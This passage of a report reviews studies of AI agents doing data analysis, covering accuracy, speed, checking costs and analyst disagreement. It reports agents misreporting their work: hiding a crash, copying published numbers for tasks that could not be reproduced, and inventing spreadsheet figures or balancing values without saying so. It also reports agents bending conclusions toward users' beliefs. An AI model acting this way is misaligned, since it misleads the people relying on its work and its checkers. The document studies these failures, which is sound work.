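Several scripts also calculated their uncertainty intervals from 200 random resamples of the data, but Perrett and colleagues want at least 1,000. Using fewer resamples makes the intervals less stable, but this is a much smaller mistake than the others.

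The eight successful scripts avoided all this by using a package called grf, which needs only two commands to estimate a treatment effect. It fits a causal forest, a method that combines many decision trees. Perrett and colleagues describe these scripts in one place as comparable to middle-ranking human entries and in another as nearly as good as the best. On coverage they did worse than most of the human entries, even though their intervals were wider. No script used Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that has repeatedly done very well in such contests.

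One reason to be cautious about the comparison is that a better prompt might have helped. Perrett and colleagues reply that writing one takes statistical expertise, so the credit would belong to the person who wrote it. This fairly answers the claim that the model replaces an expert, but many employers would have a statistician write the prompt. The model built its method from scratch in all five of the extreme scripts, so adding one line that told it to use an established package might have prevented the worst errors.

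The human entrants also probably did better than most trained analysts would have, because they were specialists who chose to compete, presumably with methods they trusted. Like the model, they could not see the data, but they could have tested their scripts on made-up data, while the model's scripts were untested first drafts.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that this model's first drafts need checking before use, but weaker evidence about newer models or agents that correct their own code.

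### From a good plan to wrong code

Claude ran its own code on the real data in two of the three modes the Moorfields researchers tested, but it still made serious mistakes. The researchers instructed the model in their plan to leave the number of injections an eye had received out of the main formula, and explained why. The model often included it anyway. In four of the eight completed runs, the main result was clearly off. The published analysis found that eyes able to read five more letters on the chart at the start reached good vision at a 43% higher rate. Those four runs put the figure between 22% and 26%.

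The quality of a plan did not predict the quality of the code. Of the nine plans the model wrote itself, the two best led to some of the worst code. One excluded the injection count, but its code included it. The other treated vision as a continuous measurement, but its code treated it as a set of categories and crashed. The model then corrected the code and reported the new results without mentioning the crash. The least specific plan led to the most accurate selection of eyes. Nine plans are too few to show that detail doesn't help, but they show that a supervisor who approves a plan without reading the code can miss a serious error.

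Many of the mistakes also recurred in fresh sessions. All six runs in the chat and coding modes that followed the model's own plan dropped the same 184 eyes. Somebody who ran the analysis three times and got the same number of eyes each time would have been falsely reassured. By contrast, the scripts that Perrett and colleagues collected gave such different answers that a second run would often have exposed the problem.

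None of the original runs checked whether the data met the statistical model's assumptions. When the researchers explicitly asked for these checks, the AI model carried them out in 17 of 18 runs.

### Rerunning a published analysis

Reproducing a published result means getting it again from the original data. If the original code is also available, the question, data and method are already settled, and the analyst only has to get the code to run and find the right number in its output. Two studies of this task seem to reach opposite conclusions about AI.

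In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results from a social science paper, look for errors in its code and propose two further checks of its conclusions. Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. The remaining teams, called "AI-led", were not supposed to read the paper, data or code. They passed everything to ChatGPT and followed its guidance.

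| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A major error was one that could affect the paper's claims, such as a mistake in constructing a key variable. Teams without AI found more than twice as many of these as teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance. AI assistance may have led people to read the code less closely. As Brodeur and colleagues note, the teams without AI may also have tried harder because they knew what the experiment was about.

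The AI-led teams used GPT-4 or GPT-4o in a chat window, not agents in the current sense, and people passed files and error messages back and forth. ChatGPT could run Python itself, but the original code was in R or Stata, so the teams often had to run code on their own computers. Brodeur and colleagues regard 37% as a lower bound on what AI could do.

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested two agents, Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex. They set 221 tasks from 54 papers, such as finding a particular coefficient, and ran each task three times. Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and Codex 62.1%. A paper counted as reproduced only if every task from it was right, and on this measure Claude Code scored 78.0% and Codex 35.8%.

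Much of the gap came from trouble getting old code to run. Published code often needs software that is not installed, or refers to folders on the author's computer. Claude Code fixed every such problem. Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks, although its prompt included extra help with these problems. About a quarter of the answers it did produce were wrong.

Claude Code's 93.4% and the human teams' 94% can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of individual results and the second is a share of teams that reproduced everything they were assigned. The two studies also used different papers, and Alizadeh and colleagues had no human group. Apart from ten tasks that were impossible by design, they kept only results that came out identically when people ran the code three times. Brodeur and colleagues had also checked in advance that their chosen results could be reproduced.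 Both scores would probably be lower on an ordinary set of published papers, where some of the code doesn't work for anyone.

The agents have improved, though. On the hardest level of CORE-Bench, an older benchmark of this kind, the best agent in 2024 scored 19%, and one using Claude Opus 4.1 later scored 51%. When Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code on the social science part of the benchmark, with names and titles removed, it scored 88.9%. The three scores do not cover exactly the same tasks, but that is unlikely to account for so large a rise.

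### When the agent can see the published answer

In their main test, Alizadeh and colleagues withheld the published paper so that the agents couldn't read the answers instead of calculating them. When they repeated the test with the paper included, overall accuracy rose slightly, to 94.5% for Claude Code and 65.4% for Codex.

The drawback showed in the ten impossible tasks, which were missing some of the data or code. The right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result from the files supplied. In a third version of the test, the agents had the paper and were told to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the published ones. The table shows how often the agents correctly reported that a task was impossible.

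| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 100% | 100% |
| Code, data and the paper | 63% | 90% |
| All of these and the instruction to match the paper | 70% | 60% |

With the paper at hand, Claude Code gave a number in 11 of its 30 attempts at tasks that had no obtainable answer. The agents tended to take these numbers from the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last row to the instruction, but Claude Code's score had already fallen when it was given the paper alone. Only Codex did worse with the instruction than with the paper alone. Ten tasks are too few to show which agent is more prone to giving a number when no answer can be obtained.

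The same instruction raised Codex's overall accuracy to 74.1% and almost eliminated its failures to answer. Some of that gain probably came from persisting with code that was hard to get working. But on tasks that can be reproduced, a copied number scores as well as a calculated one, so accuracy alone cannot show how much of the gain came from copying.

The results on CORE-Bench raise the same doubt. Both agents scored 100% on its social science tasks when they could see the titles and authors' names. Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5% when these were hidden. Anyone using an agent to audit a published result should therefore withhold that result until the agent has finished.

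### Rebuilding a result from its description

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a harder task, which was to write the analysis code themselves from the original data. In early trials the agents often copied results they could see, so the researchers gave them only the data, a description of the methods and empty versions of the tables. The study used 48 economics and political science papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced. The task is roughly what a trained analyst does when a colleague explains an analysis and asks them to repeat it.

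The agents' coefficients had the same sign as the published ones in 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the agent. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. For the best agent, over 80% of the coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published value, the usual margin for a 95% interval. These figures leave out coefficients that an agent failed to produce. The best agent produced 86% of all the coefficients, so counting the missing ones as failures would lower its 80% to about 70%. Even the agent with the most near-perfect tables reproduced only about a quarter of the tables that closely.

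GPT-5.4 had both the best and worst scores for matching signs, in two different scaffolds, the software that lets a model open files and run code. A firm that uses the same model with other tools may therefore see very different results from those in a test.

The agents' estimates also varied from run to run. Kohler and colleagues had two of them attempt each of 20 papers three times. The overall grade for a table usually stayed about the same. But when they compared individual coefficients between attempts, 25% to 32% of the pairs differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error, a gap often large enough to change a finding from significant to insignificant.

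Some of these failures were not the agents' fault. In one case, the data identified political parties by number, and the paper did not give the number for the Democrats. One agent assumed it was 100 and another, correctly, 200. Kohler and colleagues used a language model to trace the causes of such discrepancies, and it most often attributed them to gaps or contradictions in the paper. That finding is uncertain, because human reviewers confirmed only 33 of the 49 causes they checked. Nobody gave the same descriptions to human analysts. They would also have had to guess in places, although they could have written to the author.

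### Interpreting the output

In the Moorfields study, the model nearly always copied numbers correctly from its output into its summary, but it was less reliable at explaining what the numbers meant. Of the 17 summaries the researchers graded, eight were fully satisfactory, seven had minor problems and two contained serious errors.

One of the two was that a particular drug was better at restoring good vision, although the published analysis had found no difference. The other began with a coding error. The model had switched from R to Python and divided the patients' follow-up into far too many short intervals, giving 83,088 rows of data instead of 35,949. The output implied that eyes with better vision at the start kept good vision for less time. This result was described as paradoxical and explained in the summary, when it should have prompted a search for a mistake. An eye doctor would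 probably have been suspicious at once. But the faulty run scored much higher than the published analysis on a standard measure of predictive accuracy, 0.867 against 0.749, so someone who looked only at that number would have thought it the better analysis.

### How many mistakes trained analysts make

Published work by trained analysts also contains errors. For each of their events, Brodeur and colleagues chose two papers, published in leading journals, in which they had already found coding mistakes. The authors, reviewers and editors had all missed those mistakes.

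Across all three groups, teams looking for the known errors missed an average of 85% of them. AI-led teams did worst, but the estimated differences between the groups imply that even teams without AI missed nearly four in five. The teams had only seven hours and other tasks to finish, and an auditor with a week might do much better. Still, having a trained person read code for an afternoon is a weak safeguard, whether a human or an AI wrote the code.

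The reference analysis in the Moorfields study had a flaw that Claude's analysis shared. Some patients had two treated eyes in the data, and both the published code and Claude's code treated those eyes as independent. Two eyes in one person are more alike than eyes in different people, so treating them as independent tends to make results look more certain than they are. A test that scores an agent only by its agreement with published work would not penalize it for repeating this kind of mistake.

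The statisticians in the 2016 competition also had trouble with uncertainty. Many of their intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. The intervals in three entries averaged 0.78, 4.97 and 6.08 standard deviations in width, so those in at least two entries were several times as wide as a large effect and of little practical use. The accuracy of the statisticians' effect estimates varied much less than the model's. The standard deviation of the RMSE was 0.029 across the human entries, compared with 709 across the Codex scripts that ran, even after Perrett and colleagues removed the two worst.

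## How much faster are machines, and when does speed help?

A fixed formula or a trained model can score a case in a fraction of a second, clearly faster than a person. AI agents are harder to compare with people because they do whole tasks, and someone then has to check the work. Two studies timed agents and people on the same tasks, and in both the agents finished much sooner but did worse work.

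### Two timed comparisons

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared freelancers with AI agents on 16 office tasks, four of them in data analysis. They hired 48 freelancers with relevant experience, three for each task, and recorded their computer activity. The four agents were two commercial products, ChatGPT Agent and Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A program scored the work at several checkpoints.

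On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them eight or nine times as fast. The researchers could estimate costs only for OpenHands, which cost $0.94 per task with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude. A freelancer cost $24.79 per task, so the agent saved 96.2% and 90.4%, respectively.

However, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and some of the failures were hard to notice. One agent could not read the figures on scanned bills, so it filled a spreadsheet with plausible invented numbers without saying so. Another had trouble extracting numbers from the company reports it was given, so it searched the web for others to use instead.

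About a quarter of the freelancers used AI tools themselves. Compared with freelancers who used no AI, those who used it for a single step worked 24.3% faster, and those who relied on it for the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and correct its output. The second figure comes from about three people, who may also have been less skilled, but it is consistent with the 2024 reproduction experiment, in which AI-led teams took longer than teams without AI.

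*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents on much longer tasks. Each task was to build a spreadsheet that projects a company's finances, for example to decide what to pay for it or whether it can repay a loan. Finance professionals with two to five years' experience built ten of these from scratch, and so did agents running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Graders scored each result and noted when starting again would be quicker than fixing it.

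| | Experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 18.3 hours | 0.97 hours | 0.71 hours |
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Spreadsheets that needed a restart | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 was about 19 times as fast as the experts and outscored them on three of the ten tasks. However, both agents often entered fixed numbers instead of formulas, so the spreadsheet looked complete but did not update when somebody changed an assumption. In several cases, the two sides of a balance sheet matched only because an agent had made up a value to close the gap.

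The experts might have been faster in their usual jobs, because in the test they could not use their normal plug-ins and had to follow an unfamiliar scoring guide. Before the test, a finance professional had estimated an average of 12.5 hours per task, which would still make GPT-5.4 about 13 times as fast. The scores are less certain than the times, because different people graded the human and the AI work, so a gap of six points could partly reflect stricter marking of one group.

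### The time that checking takes

Before anyone relies on an agent's work, somebody should check it and redo it if it is bad. If the machine takes $m$ hours, the check takes $v$ hours, a person would need $h$ hours to do the task, and the chance of a redo is $r$, then the expected time is

$$m + v + rh.$$

This is less than $h$, the time without the machine, when

$$v < (1-r)h - m.$$

GPT-5.4 takes 0.97 hours and the experts take 18.3. If there is a 10% chance that the output needs redoing, the machine saves time as long as checking takes less than 15.5 hours. If half of the outputs need redoing, the limit falls to about 8.2 hours.

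Graders in the finance study spent over 2.5 hours on each task, which gives a rough idea of how long a careful check takes. Using that figure and the restart rates in the table, GPT-5.4's expected time is 0.97 + 2.5 + 0.2 × 18.3, or about 7.1 hours. For Opus 4.6 it is 0.71 + 2.5 + 0.6 × 18.3, or about 14.2 hours. With checking and restarts included, GPT-5.4 is 2.6 times as fast as the experts instead of 19 times, and Opus 4.6 is 1.3 times as fast instead of 26 times. An employer would expect to wait twice as long for a usable spreadsheet with Opus 4.6 as with GPT-5.4, even though Opus finishes its own work sooner.

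These estimates are rough. Two restarts in ten tasks are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56% (95% interval). The calculation leaves out smaller repairs to the spreadsheets that did not need a restart. But it favors the experts by assuming that nobody checks their work, although one of their ten spreadsheets needed a restart too.

OpenAI's own figures show a similar drop. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations that took professionals an average of seven hours. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark claimed that leading models were roughly 100 times faster than experts. The researchers also estimated how long a task takes when an expert tries the model first, reviews its output and does the task by hand if the output is unsatisfactory. In *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint on how to measure the time AI saves, Lijo (2026)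 points out that by these estimates, work with GPT-5 is only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast as work without it. Lijo calculates that review time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if every output were good.

### When a check misses an error

The formula for expected time assumes that the check catches every bad output. If it misses some, the machine looks even faster, because nobody redoes work they wrongly believe is good. Suppose 20% of GPT-5.4's spreadsheets are unusable and the check catches half of them. The average time falls from 7.1 hours to 5.3, but one in ten of the spreadsheets people then use is bad.

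Lijo suggests working out how many hours a missed error would have to take to put right before it cancelled the time saved. This break-even point is the hours saved per task divided by the increase in the share of finished work that contains an undetected error. In the example, the machine saves 13 hours per task. If the experts would have made no such errors, the increase is 10 percentage points and the break-even point is 13/0.1, or 130 hours. The machine still saves time overall if a bad spreadsheet takes less than 130 hours to put right. That may be true of an internal budget but is unlikely to be true of a takeover. Krumdick and colleagues note that an error of one percentage point in the discount rate, which converts future earnings into today's money, can change a company's estimated value by hundreds of millions of dollars.

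How long should a check take? Lijo's answer assumes that a draft has at most one serious error and that a reader who keeps looking finds it after $\kappa$ minutes on average. The chance of still not having found it after $V$ minutes is $e^{-V/\kappa}$. Each extra minute of checking is therefore worth less than the one before, and the reader should stop when it is worth less than a minute. This happens at

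$$V = \kappa \ln\frac{q(c-R)}{\kappa},$$

where $q$ is the chance that the draft contains an error, $c$ is the cost in minutes of missing it and $R$ is the cost of repairing it if the reader finds it.

Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reader should check each one for about 12 minutes. If 1% do, less than a minute is enough. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts are released with an error. A more accurate machine would therefore save time but not make the finished work more reliable until its error rate fell below 0.85%, at which point checking would no longer be worthwhile.

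This holds only for a reader who knows how often the machine is wrong. Lijo had an AI model review AI-written briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When told the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, it let none through. The experiment involved no people, but a human reviewer who had heard exaggerated claims about a machine's accuracy would have the same reason to check less.

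### Decisions that cannot wait

Checking also delays the decision, and the cost of delay varies widely. If each hour of waiting costs $d$, a check that takes $v$ hours is worth the delay only if it prevents an expected loss of more than $dv$. A company that has spent months negotiating a takeover loses little by waiting a day for somebody to check the valuation, and the same is true of most scientific studies. An agent's speed is still useful in such cases because it saves labour and makes it practical to run an analysis many times.

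A bank has seconds to decide whether to let a payment through, because it may never recover the money once it has gone. No team of people could read every payment in that time, so a machine has to score them all and people can look only at the few it stops. Traders face similar time limits, since an attractive price may disappear within moments.

Speed also matters in treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that requires early antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis at one hospital. For 285 of them, the hospital's software put an early warning in the patient's record and automatically notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours for these patients and 3.0 hours for those who received standard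 care. Over the following 28 days, the median number of days alive and out of hospital was 24.1 with the warnings and 22.5 without.

This is good evidence that the faster system helped patients, but it doesn't show how much the software contributed, because the study tested the warning and the pharmacist together. The benefit also depends on how fast people already are. In a trial at a Thai hospital in the same review, alerts from a trained model cut the median wait for antibiotics only from 50 minutes to 46.

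An early alert helps only if someone acts on it. In an independent test, the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals have used, missed two-thirds of cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025). *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged just 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. Ignoring most of them may have been a sensible use of the staff's time, but it also meant losing the benefit of early warning when an alert was correct.

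### How speed multiplies an error

A fast system can also repeat a mistake many times before anyone stops it. On 1 August 2012, a software failure at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, led to losses of over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock markets, published an account of the failure, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. It did not analyse data or predict prices.

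In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Two years later it moved the part of the code that made Power Peg stop once an order was complete, without retesting the function. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and no one checked the installation.

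When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. A clerk who made the same mistake by hand, at one order a minute, would have sent 45 wrong orders in that time.

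People had chances to prevent or limit the damage. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem while the system was still sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there as well.

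A limit can contain this kind of failure if the software enforces it. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up. At the average rate its positions grew that morning, Knight would have passed this limit in about a second. But the limit was not connected to the software that sent the orders. It also did not appear on the screen that staff used to monitor risk, so they could see that Knight had exceeded the limit only if they already knew what it was.

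An automatic stop cuts the system off when it passes a limit or behaves abnormally. The SEC criticised Knight for having no such procedure for this software, and no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Even a crude comparison would have caught millions of orders going out to fill 212 incoming ones. Staff also lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting it would have been safer than trying to repair it while it traded.

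In a staged release, a firm tries a new system on a small share of its work before relying on it fully. Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but the trading programme it was written for did not start until 1 August, so all eight servers began handling those orders that morning. The firm could have sent the first orders through one server and added the others after checking the results. The SEC concluded that having a second person check the installation could have revealed the missed server and averted the failure.

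An insurer could protect itself in the same way when it introduces a new fraud model. It might let the model hold up only 1% of claims in the first week, and have the software suspend the model if the share of claims it flags suddenly doubles. The suspension would sometimes be a false alarm, for instance when a storm brings in thousands of unusual but honest claims. Work would then be slower for a few hours while somebody looked into it.

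## Why do competent analysts reach different answers from the same data?

AI agents are fast enough to run the same analysis dozens of times, and they often get different answers. Teams of human experts do too. Coding errors explain some of the disagreement, but much of it remains among analyses without obvious mistakes, because there is usually more than one reasonable way to answer a question from a dataset.

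### How one choice can reverse a result

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents the trading records of a large American share fund and asked whether trading in it grew between 2015 and 2024. The agents could count the shares that changed hands or the dollars that buyers paid for them. Those that counted dollars typically found that volume rose by 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%.

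Both answers are right, because one counts shares, the other counts dollars, and the fund's price rose a great deal over the decade. If 100 shares trade at $200 one day and 80 trade at $400 on a later day, share volume falls by 20% while dollar volume rises by 60%. A broker who charges per share would want the first figure, and someone studying how much money moves through the market would want the second.

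Choices that look like technicalities can also reverse a result. The agents also tested whether the market had become more efficient, and many of them measured autocorrelation, the extent to which one price change predicts the next. In an efficient market it should be close to zero. A move from −0.10 to −0.05 is an increase with the minus sign and a decrease without it. Agents that kept the sign and agents that dropped it found opposite typical trends, one of +1.6% a year and the other of −0.6%.

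Ten analytical choices with two options each allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different analyses. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths. An honest analyst may take one path without noticing the others, and the reader sees only that path.

### What happens when many teams analyse the same data

In a many-analyst study, independent analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, and nine did not. Estimates of the odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 11% lower than for light-skinned players to nearly three times as high, with a median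 of 31% higher. The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other variables.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In a random sample of 20 of these teams, about 22% of the estimates were significantly negative, 19% were significantly positive and the rest neither. The teams' estimates explained only about a third of the variation in their written conclusions, so teams with similar results could disagree about what they had found.

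Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one, because they could choose between two measures of immigration and six of policy support. Immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits and increase support for public healthcare, in which case two teams with opposite findings could both be right. In their *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke answered that they had wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Engzell's point means that the spread in results overstates how much experts would disagree about a precise question, but published studies often make claims about the broad question.

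The largest of these projects was in finance. According to Gao and Xiao, Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses about the quality of a financial market. The estimates varied between teams by about as much as a single team's standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary if the team repeated the same analysis on new samples. Menkveld's group called the variation between teams a "nonstandard error". If the two errors are equal and independent, the total uncertainty is √2, or about 1.4, times the uncertainty given in a single report.

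The problem also occurs outside social science and finance. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a study in which 70 teams analysed the same set of brain scans, and each prepared the images differently. Such studies are rare because they take so much work. The finance project involved 343 researchers and took the equivalent of 27 years of one person's time.

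### Do AI agents agree with each other?

Gao and Xiao repeated the finance project on a newer dataset with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 50 using its Opus 4.6. This cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours of running time. The agents disagreed much as people do, usually for reasons that were easy to identify. The choice between measuring in dollars and measuring in shares explained 95% of the variation in their estimates of trading volume.

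The choice of method also varied by model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while all the Opus agents used the variance ratio. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 Codex agents running OpenAI models, 34 of them measured volume in shares. The interquartile range of the volume estimates, which is the width of the middle half, fell from 10.7 percentage points to 1.7. A firm that used only Codex could have concluded that the answer was settled, when the agents agreed because nearly all of them had chosen the same measure.

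The agents also explored fewer options than the human teams had. All 150 fitted a straight trend line, and none used an approach based on relative changes, which 58% of the human teams had chosen. The instructions were to give an average change per year, which may have steered the agents towards a trend line.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* found more variety when Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each analysed the immigration data 20 times. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run, against 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of human teams. The agents' plans included several methods that no human plan mentioned, although both agents varied their selection of countries less than people did. The agents' estimates were close to the human ones on most outcomes. Agents therefore don't always explore less than people, but the number of models exaggerates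 their variety because many of the extra models were repeated checks on one preferred analysis.

Scientists usually try to resolve disagreements by criticising each other's work, so Gao and Xiao had AI reviewers send each agent written comments. In response, 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, but the changes went in different directions and the spread of their results stayed almost the same. After the agents then read the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80% to 99% among those that converged on the same kind of measure.

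The apparent progress is doubtful because the agents switched measures in both directions. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the top-rated reports had contained a good argument for one measure, the agents should have moved mostly towards it. Gao and Xiao concluded that the agents were largely imitating what they had read.

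### Opinions and instructions

A person who asks for an analysis often has a view about the answer, and may mention it. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested how much this matters in 4,946 runs with four models and three datasets, including the red-card data. They used five versions of the prompt. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as true. The other two told the agent to search for supporting evidence, and the more insistent one added that the user did not care how it was found.

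The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the sceptical prompt and the most insistent one by 34 percentage points on one dataset and 66 on another. Whether the prompt merely called the hypothesis true or false had a modest effect by comparison. Results also varied by model under the same prompt. A separate AI auditor rejected about a third of all runs and more than half of the runs whose prompts asked for support. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between prompts but did not close it.

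*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* separated opinions from instructions in the same way. The table shows how many of each agent's 20 runs concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy.

| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| States that the analyst believes the hypothesis and favours tougher immigration laws | 5 | 4 |
| Instructs the agent to select the results closest to the hypothesis | 18 | 5 |

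The stated belief changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates, and the small rise in supportive conclusions could easily be chance. The instruction greatly changed Claude Code's conclusions but hardly changed its estimates, so someone who checked only the numbers would have missed the effect. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, a difference within the margin of error.

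The study attributes the reversal mainly to missing rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, such as four significant results out of six, compared with eight under the instruction. But if 18 runs under the instruction ended in support and only 12 lacked a rule, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have supported the hypothesis too, so writing down a rule gave little protection. Some of the rules were easy to satisfy, and one run announced its rule only after seeing the results.

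### Opposite beliefs, opposite findings

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief alone can have a large effect on an analysis. They used four disputed questions, including whether immigration affects support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. For each question, 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a short paragraph stating one belief, and another 20 received one stating the opposing belief. All 160 prompts asked for a rigorous analysis, and none asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in batches of ten, looking at the results after each batch, and then chose one model to report.

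Agents with a pro-immigration belief tended to report that immigration increases support for the welfare state, and those with an anti-immigration belief tended to report that it reduces support. The two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020. Among 42 human teams from Breznau's project, the two camps differed by 0.028, so for the same one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, their estimates of the change in support were 2.8 percentage points apart. Miao and colleagues calculated that the agents reproduced 72% of the human gap. The comparison is slightly inexact because they classified human teams by whether the teams had expected the hypothesis to be true, which is not quite the same as being for or against immigration.

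The gap appeared even without a real relationship in the data. Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which should remove any such relationship, and the two groups of agents still differed by 0.008.

The records of each run show that both groups got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and grew again when each agent picked one analysis to report. Two agents with opposite beliefs saw essentially the same result from a simple regression, in which more immigration went with less support, and each responded in a way that would be reasonable from a human analyst. The anti-immigration agent treated the result as evidence for the hypothesis, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between the countries were responsible and planned a model to control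 for them.

Agents also tended to choose measures that suited their beliefs. Analyses that used the number of immigrants already living in a country mostly gave negative results, while those that used recent arrivals were more likely to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using recent arrivals.

An AI review did not eliminate the gaps above, which come only from reports that passed it. An AI agent first examined each report and repaired faulty methods. A different model, GPT-5.4, then judged whether the analysis still contained an error serious enough that nobody should trust the estimate. It passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), with no significant difference between the opposing sides. Three people with PhD-level statistical training answered the same question for a sample of 40 reports and passed 31 (78%) by majority vote.

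These pass rates do not show that the analyses were free of errors. Reviewers saw only a summary of the methods and would not have noticed a mistake in the code. The human reviewers also agreed only weakly with one another. But the summaries were about as detailed as what readers normally get in a published article, and it was hard to tell from them that a belief had influenced the result.

A belief mattered much more here than in the other two studies. One likely reason is that Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, whereas *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* compared one belief with a neutral prompt. That study also averaged all the estimates in a run, which would hide any bias in choosing which one to report. Miao's agents worked through ten rounds of results before choosing, so the belief had many more chances to influence them. The models also differed, and nobody has yet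 varied these conditions one at a time.

### The m-value

A reviewer can judge the reported analysis but cannot tell how many others the analyst tried or could have tried. To address this, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value (short for "multiverse value"), the probability that another acceptable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one.

Suppose agents run 1,000 acceptable analyses, and 30 of them give an effect at least as large as the reported one, in the same direction. If the researcher had committed to that direction beforehand, the m-value is 30/1,000, or 0.03. Otherwise, Miao and colleagues double it to 0.06, to allow for equally extreme results in the other direction. With $T$ for the result of a randomly drawn analysis and $t_0$ for the reported result, the two-sided version is

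$$m = 2\min\{P(T \le t_0),\ P(T \ge t_0)\}.$$

A p-value is the probability that the same analysis of new data would give a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The m-value measures how unusual a result is among those that other acceptable analyses of the same data would produce. One human team on the immigration project reported an estimate about 12 standard errors below zero. Its p-value is tiny, so chance in the sample could hardly explain the estimate, but its m-value was 0.03, which means very few other acceptable analyses would have produced it.

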